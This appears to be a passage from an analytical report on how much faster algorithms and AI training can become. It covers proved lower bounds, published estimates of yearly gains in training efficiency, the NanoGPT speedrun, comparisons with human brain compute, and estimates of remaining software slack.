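A proved lower bound is the strongest evidence that an algorithm can't be made much faster. The standard example is sorting by comparing pairs of items. A list of n items can have n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) different orders, and the program has to tell them all apart. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. The program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

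Any sorting method based on comparisons needs at least 18.49 million of them in the worst case to sort a million items. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges sorted lists, never needs more than 18.95 million, so another comparison-based method could reduce that worst case by at most about 2.5 percent. AlphaDev's sorting routines are faster because they use more efficient machine instructions.

The bound doesn't apply to programs that sort without comparing items. Counting sort, which tallies how often each value occurs, takes about 4n steps to sort n small whole numbers.

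Sometimes a lower bound is obvious. Any program that finds the run with the largest sum has to read all n numbers, so no algorithm can beat Kadane's method by more than a constant factor. Some of the families that barely changed in Sherry and Thompson's data may have started with an optimal algorithm.

Bounds that cover every possible method are otherwise rare. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports a November 2026 proof by an OpenAI model that the matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4. If the proof is correct, no later method can lower the exponent, although the constant factor could still fall a great deal.

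For most problems, computer scientists have had only conditional bounds. Fine-grained complexity, the field that studies these bounds, links problems by reductions, which are ways of solving one problem with a program for another. If a fast program for problem B would give a fast program for 3SUM, and nobody can speed up 3SUM, then B is probably hard too. Researchers used 3SUM and APSP this way to explain why nobody had found faster algorithms for dozens of other problems.

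Claude's algorithm refuted both assumptions, and reductions that had been used to argue that problems were hard then gave faster algorithms for some of those problems. Comparing two tree-shaped structures, such as folded RNA molecules, had taken about n³ steps and now takes n^2.9995. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) notes that many lower bounds in geometry are no longer supported. Some weaker assumptions have not been refuted. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it still plausible that 3-SAT takes almost exponential time, which would preserve weaker versions of many other bounds.

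Like the sorting bound, the proved lower bounds for 3SUM and APSP covered only restricted types of program. For example, programs that solve APSP using only additions and minimums need about n³ operations. Claude's algorithm avoids that limit by converting the problem into counting triangles in a network, which it does with ordinary multiplication.

### What the record implies about undiscovered algorithms

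A long period without progress turned out to be weak evidence that an algorithm is optimal. No one had improved the exponent for 3SUM in decades, and Strassen's 49 multiplications for complex 4-by-4 matrices remained the best known for 56 years. Two experts, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, had tried approaches similar to Claude's without success, though they used different algebraic identities.

Claude's algorithm builds on work that Schönhage published in 1981 and Coppersmith in 1982, much as the solvers of the late 1990s built on Gomory's cuts. Some of the remaining improvements therefore probably combine published ideas that no one has yet tried together. Once a new algorithm exists, people can often simplify it. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, by Chan, Itakura and colleagues (November 2026), gave a different fast method for 3SUM and extended the approach to sums of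 any fixed odd number of terms.

More computing power may help people find such improvements faster. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that there may always be many decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on existing computers. This would explain why gains from software and hardware have often been similar in size. The AI discoveries of October 2026 fit this idea, since a large increase in automated search produced many results at once.

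Even with far more search, most of the gains in this cluster were too small or came with too much overhead to speed up any real program. Progress by human researchers had already slowed before AI was used. Sherry and Thompson found that the share of algorithm families improved per decade fell after the 1970s, perhaps because many algorithms were already optimal or the easy improvements were gone.

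For a single exact problem without a proved lower bound, the most likely outcome in any given decade is no useful improvement, but there is a small chance of a very large one. The average improvement across many problems is easier to forecast, as the solver records show, but only for software that combines many techniques and steadily gains new ones.

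## Measuring how fast AI training becomes more efficient

Researchers measure progress in training efficiency by choosing a level of capability, such as a test score, and tracking how much compute it takes to train a model to that level. They use capability because a language model, unlike a sorting program, has no single right output. If reaching the same score takes 10^24 FLOPs one year and 10^23 the next, software efficiency has grown tenfold.

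"Software" here means the design of the network, the training procedure and the data, which is everything except the amount of compute. The measure counts FLOPs, not seconds, so it leaves out most of the gains described in earlier sections. FlashAttention, for example, shortens a training run but slightly increases its FLOPs.

The most direct method is to pick a capability level, list the models that reached it, and plot their training compute against their release dates. The slope is the rate of progress. Few models are at any one level, so a single pair can distort the result. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that training becomes 5¹², or about 244 million, times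 more efficient each year.

The alternative is to assume a formula that links compute, date and capability, and fit it to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but a wrong formula gives a wrong rate. Both methods require each model's training compute, which companies rarely publish.

### Effective compute in a worked example

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the calculation with invented numbers.

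A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOPs. In 2026 it trains a new one with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs and better software. The company also has a scaling curve for its 2025 software, which shows how capability rises with compute when the software stays the same. According to this curve, the old software would need 10^26 FLOPs to match the new model.

efficiency gain = 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25) = 3.3

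effective compute = 3 × 10^25 × 3.3 = 10^26

The new model has ten times the effective compute of the old one, with a factor of 3 from more compute and a factor of 3.3 from better software. The result depends on extrapolation, because the company never trained a model with its 2025 software and 10^26 FLOPs.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used the direct method on image recognition. By 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had, so efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

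*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, fits a formula to language models from 2012 to 2023. The formula builds on a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) from its number of weights and the amount of training text. In the formula, better software has the same effect as more weights or more text, and this effect grows at a constant rate. The paper finds that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5 to 64 times.

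The formula assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time, but the companies with the most compute may also have the best software. The formula can't easily separate the two effects. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower for this reason. But a later estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker was again 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 40.

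Tests also go out of date, because the best models soon answer nearly every question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Each model has a capability and each test a difficulty, and when the two are equal the expected score is 50 percent. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The researchers then assumed that

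capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share their data and training methods but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

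| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7–50 |

With a lower k, compute explains less of the improvement, and the formula attributes the rest to software. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the other families. The best models' capability rose by 0.55 a year in total, so software contributed just over half of that rise on the central estimate.

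Aaron Scher's 2025 estimates are much higher, at 16 to 60 times a year. They measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed falls once a model has reached a given level. Critics object that the high figure comes from two unusually inefficient models. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed, any ordinary successor makes progress look fast, as in the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5. Scher's overall guess was 20 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, puts the range of published estimates at 3 to 60.

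Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough check on the rate of improvement. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the way scores rise with compute in other GPT models to estimate that training became 2 to 5 times more efficient each year.

Its overall best guess, published in 2026, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. The estimate includes post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, in which developers teach it to reason, write code and follow instructions. Few companies publish how much compute these stages take, so this part has the least data behind it.

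| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2–40 |
| Scher (2025) | Catch-up | 16–60 | 2–200 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 combined tests | 6 | 1–50 |
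| Epoch AI (2026) | All training | 10 | 2–50 |

All six estimates suggest that AI training probably becomes several times more efficient each year. But they share much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

AI companies know how much compute their own models used. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released some of the company's internal measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the loss that Anthropic's models reached in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

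机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese article on the statement, reports that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOPs, and many with far less. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOPs in a single training run.

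This is strong evidence that software efficiency is growing fast, but it doesn't give a yearly rate, because calculating one would require knowing each model's compute. It also doesn't mean that progress needs little hardware. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. An estimate based only on final training runs leaves out most of that compute.

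The figures also show how much pretraining loss misses. The capability index in the table is Anthropic's own combination of many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Between June 2024 and February 2025, the index rose by more than 10 points while the loss stayed the same, so the improvement came from later stages of training. The same happened at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal losses but scored 127 and 149.

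OpenAI published pretraining losses measured on code that it kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. This doesn't mean that software efficiency is growing seven times as fast, because more compute also lowers the loss. Growth in the capability index has not sped up as much.

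*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the same data that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. But the set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of the measurement.

### Gains that grow with scale

A gain of 10 times a year compounds to a factor of a million in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Epoch AI points out that their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

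Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern parts one at a time with older ones. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern part | Older part | Gain in efficiency |
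|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Multiplying separate gains overstates the total. Multiplying the gains from four of the changes predicted a 3.43-fold improvement, but a network with all four older parts was only 1.33 times less efficient (2.7 times by another way of reading the curves). The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in its original car.

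Even with estimates from other papers for data, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, the total efficiency gain at this scale was about 76-fold. The estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues found the missing factor when they varied the scale. They compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOPs and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extending the two curves to 10^23 FLOPs gives a factor of more than 20,000.

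The researchers' revised figures divide the gain at 2023 compute budgets as follows. The percentages are shares on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes tested | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

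In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Training smaller models on more text, like switching to Transformers, saves more compute in larger runs. Together, these two changes account for nearly 90 percent of the total efficiency gain, which was a factor of 3,360 over eleven years, or 2.1 per year.

The measured rate of progress depends on which model the researcher uses as a baseline. Suppose a company invents nothing new and keeps training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Its software efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

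### How far the evidence for scale dependence reaches

The estimate at 10^23 FLOPs extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which covered 10^13 to 10^18 FLOPs. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17, so the LSTM curve extends a million times beyond its last data point. Between the two measured points, the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42, which would make it about 14,000-fold at 10^23 FLOPs. An exponent a quarter lower would give about 2,000, and one a quarter higher about 93,000. Even 10^23 FLOPs is small by current standards, since the Beam model used about 3.3 × 10^24.

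The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs scale, because developers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. With better settings at each size, the LSTM curve might be steeper and the gap smaller. Earlier studies also disagree about how much the choice of network affects scaling. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs on speech data, while Bansal and colleagues found little difference in 2022 between several translation networks, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid.

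Scale dependence still plausibly explains much of the measured gain between 2012 and 2023, but it can't explain as much of the progress since then. Leading language models were already Transformers in 2020, so comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b excludes the switch to Transformers, the largest item in the table. The two models also used about the same compute. A gain of 2 to 5 times a year compounds to about 30 to 3,000 times over five years. A better balance of model size and training text accounts for a factor of perhaps 3.7, and the mixture-of-experts design for about 2. The remaining factor of roughly 4 to 400 must come from other improvements.

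Davidson's example shows how much the effect could matter in a single year. To remove the effect, the company would use its 2026 software to train a model with only 10^25 FLOPs, the amount it used in 2025, and then measure how much compute its 2025 software needs to match that model. In the example, the 2025 software needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs, so the efficiency gain is 2.5 times instead of 3.3. Davidson expects the true difference to be small for companies that compare their software with last year's, but no company has published the measurements needed to test this.

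### Better data and distillation

Better training data is the most likely source of much of the remaining gain. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Developers now filter the text, choose the mixture of subjects, and add large amounts of synthetic data, which other models generate. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the progress in software efficiency. Companies also appear to consider data important, since Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025.

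Measured gains from data filtering alone are modest. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs in which the efficiency of most older web datasets was within a factor of 3. DCLM's developers claimed a tenfold gain for their newer dataset. Gains of this size could explain a year or two of progress at the estimated rates, but not six years.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can save much more compute. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capability of BERT, an early Google language model, and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. By the usual measure, that is a 33-fold gain. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and training both models took 103 percent of BERT's compute. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but does much less to reduce the compute needed to achieve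 a new one.

This may be one reason Scher's catch-up estimates are so high. It can't fully explain fast progress, since Ho and colleagues left out models known to be distilled and still found a gain of 6 times a year. But developers don't always disclose distillation or synthetic data, so some of the models Ho and colleagues included may have benefited from one or the other.

Developers can also raise test scores by choosing training data that resembles the tests. The compute needed for a given score then falls faster than the compute needed for real tasks. This makes Epoch AI only slightly less confident that progress is fast, because newer models have also improved at tasks the tests don't cover.

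Training reasoning models to think at length before answering raised their scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. These models also write far more tokens per answer, so the extra compute needed to run them offsets part of the training compute saved.

Data and later training stages fit the recent record better than scale dependence does. They can explain why Claude's capability rose while its pretraining loss stayed flat, and why models have kept improving without much growth in training compute. Nobody knows how much each contributes to the total, because no published experiment has varied data, post-training and network design separately at the scale of a frontier model.

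### A controlled case: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids most of these difficulties by fixing both the target and the hardware. Since May 2024, contestants have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. The contest measures training time, so faster code counts as well as better learning.

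*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the records, lists the early ones by type of change.

| Main change | Time (minutes) | Gain | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 45.0 | – | – |
| Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 31.4 | 1.43 | Learning |
| Muon, a new rule for adjusting weights | 24.9 | 1.26 | Learning |
| Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12 | Learning |
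| New activation function and other design changes | 15.2 | 1.47 | Learning |
| Muon's extra work divided among the GPUs | 13.1 | 1.16 | Code |
| Newer version of PyTorch | 12.0 | 1.09 | Code |
| Separate weights for input and output tokens | 10.8 | 1.11 | Learning |
| Extra connections between layers | 8.2 | 1.32 | Learning |
| 16-bit numbers for intermediate results | 7.8 | 1.05 | Precision |

Together these changes made training 5.8 times faster. Better learning methods account for a factor of about 4.3, and changes to code and precision for about 1.3. The split is approximate because, for instance, the design changes that brought the time to 15.2 minutes included padding a matrix to a size that suits the chip, which is a code change.

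By February 2026, the record had fallen to 95.2 seconds, according to *Aster* (2026), which describes the AI system that set it. Training was then 28 times faster than with the starting program 21 months earlier, which is a speedup of about 7 times per year. In eight attempts, Aster cut 1.6 seconds from the previous record, mostly by refining GPU kernels. Two earlier AI systems had each improved the record by about 1 percent. These gains are much smaller than the early ones, which each cut the time by 5 to 32 percent.

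The contest confirms that training efficiency can improve several-fold a year without larger runs, new hardware or a bigger model to copy from. It is less clear whether the contest's rate applies to frontier training. The starting program had been tuned far less than a large company's software, and contestants can adjust every setting to one small target. They would also miss an invention that helps only at large scale. Some of their discoveries do work in larger models, though. Moonshot AI used Muon to train Kimi K2, one of the largest open models.

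### What the past rate shows about slack

If training a model now takes a tenth of the compute that an equally capable one took a year ago, last year's software had a slack of at least ten. The speedrun's starting program had a slack of at least 28, because later versions have reached the same loss 28 times faster on the same eight GPUs.

Some measured gains don't count fully toward slack in this sense. A company in 2020 could not have distilled its models from a teacher that didn't exist yet, so the compute for the teacher belongs in the calculation. The slack also depends on the size of the run. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, an LSTM training run could have been about six times as efficient at 10^15 FLOPs and hundreds of times as efficient at 10^22.

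The past rate of improvement doesn't show how much more efficient training can become, so the limits have to be estimated separately. Rapid gains can end abruptly, as they did for the largest-sum problem once Kadane's method came within a constant factor of the lower bound.

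## Estimating how much efficiency AI software has left to gain

Computer scientists have proved the minimum number of comparisons that any comparison-based sorting program needs, but no one has proved a similar minimum for the compute needed to train a capable AI model. Researchers therefore compare AI training with the human brain, which is known to learn well.

### Comparing a training run with a human lifetime

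The comparison starts from the brain's computing rate. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates it from the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. A neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, modeling the whole brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

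Thirty years are about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s a person does the equivalent of 10^24 FLOPs of learning by adulthood.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans. This figure is for a future model, GPT-6, which they assume would take 10^29 FLOPs to train and would be as capable as a human. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that the 10^29 comes from assuming GPT-6 would take about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

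Recent models have needed far less compute. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 FLOPs, at most 100 times the human figure. That total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" may not cover the largest models, and he guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOPs for Claude Fable 5.

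The table shows how the gap depends on the assumed brain rate and the size of the training run. Carlsmith gives less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain requires more than the rate in the last row.

| Brain rate (FLOP/s) | FLOPs in 30 years | Gap for a run of 10^26 | Gap for 10^28 | Gap for 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
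| 10^17 | 10^26 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, a model that matched a human after 10^26 FLOPs would already learn as efficiently as a person. Carlsmith's other methods leave that rate uncertain. One scales up from neural networks that imitate the retina and gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, although those networks may use many more FLOPs than the task needs.

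The gap also means little unless the model and the person can do the same things. The Beam model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs to train, only three times the human figure, but it can't do everything an adult can. It also stores many facts that no single person knows. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 24,000 times the 10^9 words a person would take in over 30 years at one word per second. People also learn by seeing, moving and trying things out, which a word count leaves out.

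The 10^24 FLOPs don't include the evolution that shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, but a model's training compute doesn't include the experiments that led to its design either. The human genome also holds only about 10^9 bits, or 125 MB, so it can't store most of what an adult knows. Comparing one lifetime with one training run is therefore reasonable, as long as the result isn't taken as the total compute needed to invent a learner from nothing.

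### How far software could go beyond the brain

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing rate wouldn't establish the minimum computation needed to match the brain's abilities. Carlsmith compares making such an estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough but not whether fewer would do.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, tries to estimate how much more efficient AI software could become. It starts from the first AI system that can fully automate AI research, which it assumes takes 10^28 FLOPs to train. On that assumption, the system learns 4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficiently than a human, with a range of 2 to 6. The paper then lists ways software could learn more efficiently than a person.

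| Possible improvement on human learning | Low factor | High factor |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size | 10 | 100,000 |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 | 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 | 300 |
| No biological constraints, such as slow signals | 3 | 100 |
| Combining the best traits of different people | 3 | 10 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 | 30 |
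| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 | 10 |
| Product | 7,290 | 9 × 10^13 |

The products are about 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlap, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to reach human learning brings the total to between 6 and 16. Davidson and colleagues had earlier estimated 9 to 17, using the larger training run of 10^29 FLOPs. If the first system able to automate AI research needs only 10^26 FLOPs, the newer range falls by two orders of magnitude, to between 4 and 14.

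The largest factor in the table comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which recommends about 20 tokens of training text per weight. If each synapse counts as a weight and each second of life as a token, the brain has 10^14 weights but only 10^9 tokens, about two million times too few. The paper's formula for the loss of a model with N weights and D tokens is approximately

loss = constant + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

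For the brain's numbers, the second term is 0.007 and the third is 1.24, so nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from a lack of data. By the same formula, a model with about 250 million weights trained on 8 billion tokens would reach the same loss. Training it would take about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOPs instead of 6 × 10^23, a saving of 4.7 orders of magnitude. Forethought calculated a saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude.

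But the formula also implies that GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on far more text, learned better than a human brain, even though its output was barely coherent. The formula describes how well language models predict text, and a second of human experience contains much more information than one token. The brain may well be short of data, but this calculation can't show by how much.

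The estimates for the other factors rest on even less evidence. Critics ask why better learning algorithms should bring at most a factor of 30 and not 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits don't help much in answering this. Landauer's principle, for example, sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which limits the FLOPs a chip can do per joule but not the FLOPs a learner needs. Davidson asked people with relevant expertise to guess several of these factors. The paper calls the distance to the limits "a massive remaining uncertainty" and says some factors could plausibly exceed its upper values.

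The true limit could therefore lie above or below the range. Past gains give some reason to doubt the upper end. Forethought cites a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, and knows of no gain much larger than that over any period. Reaching the upper end, sixteen orders of magnitude, would take eight such gains in a row.

The range also differs from performance slack because it measures how much more capable a model could become with fixed training compute, expressed as the extra compute that today's methods would need to match it. Performance slack is how much less compute could produce the same model. Reducing 10^28 FLOPs by 16 orders of magnitude would leave 10^12, which an H100 can do in about a millisecond. Nobody expects a model to learn an adult's abilities in that time, and Davidson and Houlden say that the limit on reducing compute for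 the same model could be much closer.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues from the cost of running a model that AI software is far from its efficiency limit. If a brain does 10^14 FLOP/s, an H100 can do about as much arithmetic as ten brains and rents for around $2 an hour. Greenblatt adds that brains are probably far from optimal for work such as programming. Much of the brain processes sensory input, neurons are noisy and can exchange signals only with their neighbors, and a person can't learn from thousands of lives in parallel. Software might therefore be 100 to 10 million times as efficient as a brain at such work. If it were 10,000 times as efficient, one H100 could do the work of 100,000 people.

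AI systems already outperform people on many tasks with little computation, which supports part of this argument. But the estimate of ten brains per chip covers only arithmetic, not memory. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 100 TB, the memory of about 1,250 H100s with 80 GB each. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends on finding a program much more compact than a copy of the brain, and no one has shown how compact it could be.

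### Extrapolating from the rate at which gains get harder

A limit might also show up in the research record, because discoveries should become harder to make as software approaches it. Researchers measure this with the returns to software R&D, usually called r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson describes the usual estimate:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

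Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each tenfold gain in efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. Under that assumption, one could estimate the limit from two measurements of r. For example, if r fell from 1.7 to 1.2 while efficiency rose a thousandfold, it would have fallen by about 0.17 per tenfold gain, leaving about seven more tenfold gains before the limit.

Small measurement errors greatly change the estimated limit. If the second measurement were 1.4 instead of 1.2, the limit would be 14 orders of magnitude away, and if it were 1.0, only about 4. Real measurements are much less precise than that. Forethought's paper starts from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and, after adjusting for language models and future research, uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden calculated the paper's figure for the decline, 0.17 per order of magnitude, by assuming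 that the limit was 10 orders away, so it can't serve as evidence for that limit.

Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones, because so much of the total came from the switch to Transformers and the change introduced by the Chinchilla paper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the Chinchilla change as the correction of a mistake, which can happen only once. Both changes also owed part of their benefit to larger training runs. With fixed hardware, later discoveries would bring smaller gains and r would be lower.

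MacAskill and Moorhouse make a simpler extrapolation for the decade after 2025. Training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so each tenfold increase in compute came with a 5.4-fold gain in efficiency. They expect power supplies and other limits to allow about 10,000 times more compute, or four tenfold increases. At the same ratio, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5.4^4, or roughly 1,000 after generous rounding. This forecast assumes that hardware keeps growing, so it can't be used to estimate how much efficiency could improve on existing chips.

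### Combining the kinds of slack

For a company that trains a frontier model with 10^26 FLOPs, the earlier sections give rough ranges for three factors.

| Kind of slack | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware use | 1.4 | 2 | 6 |
| Exact algorithms | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Learning efficiency | 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Product | 4 | 220 | 78,000 |

The low and middle hardware factors are the realistic limits for training runs at 56 and 40 percent MFU. At Beam's 12.8 percent, speed could increase by a factor of about 6 before reaching the practical maximum of 80 percent of peak.

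Better exact algorithms add little because most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, where the known savings are small. One level of Strassen's method would reduce the number of multiplications by a factor of 1.14 and two levels by 1.31, not counting the extra additions and data movement. The much lower exponents found in 2026 bring no gain at the matrix sizes neural networks use.

For learning efficiency, the middle and high values are the gaps between AI training and a human lifetime of learning, assuming the brain computes at 10^15 and 10^13 FLOP/s respectively. At 10^17 FLOP/s the gap would be 1, meaning no gain is left, but that would be surprising because training has recently become several times more efficient each year. The low value of 3 therefore assumes one more year of progress at the slowest rate researchers have estimated for language models. The table leaves out gains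 beyond the brain's efficiency because nobody can estimate them well enough.

Learning efficiency makes up about 85 percent of the middle product on a logarithmic scale. It is also by far the least certain factor, so better measurements of MFU would hardly reduce the uncertainty in the total.

Multiplying all the low values or all the high ones exaggerates the range, because the factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, one can measure the distance from each factor's middle value to its low or high value on a logarithmic scale, then take the square root of the sum of the squared distances. This gives a range of about 6 to 25,000 instead of 4 to 78,000. The true range is wider if the factors tend to be high or low together.

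#### Counting a gain only once

The same improvement can easily be counted in two rows. The NanoGPT speedrun's 28-fold gain, for example, includes faster kernels, so anyone who uses it as the learning factor has to leave kernels out of the hardware factor. Beam's 12.8 percent already includes the time lost to failures, so also dividing by its goodput of 77 percent would count that loss twice and raise the hardware factor from 6 to 8.

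Lower precision causes a similar problem. If a program switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and speeds up by less than a factor of two, its MFU falls, which suggests more slack than before even though the program has become faster.

#### Gains that share a bottleneck

Suppose a training run spends half its time on arithmetic and half on communication between chips, and the two don't overlap. One change halves the arithmetic, and another makes the remaining arithmetic run twice as fast. Together they make the arithmetic four times faster, but the whole run still takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of its original time, so it is only 1.6 times faster. A method that needs half as many training tokens halves both the arithmetic and the communication, so its gain does multiply with the others.

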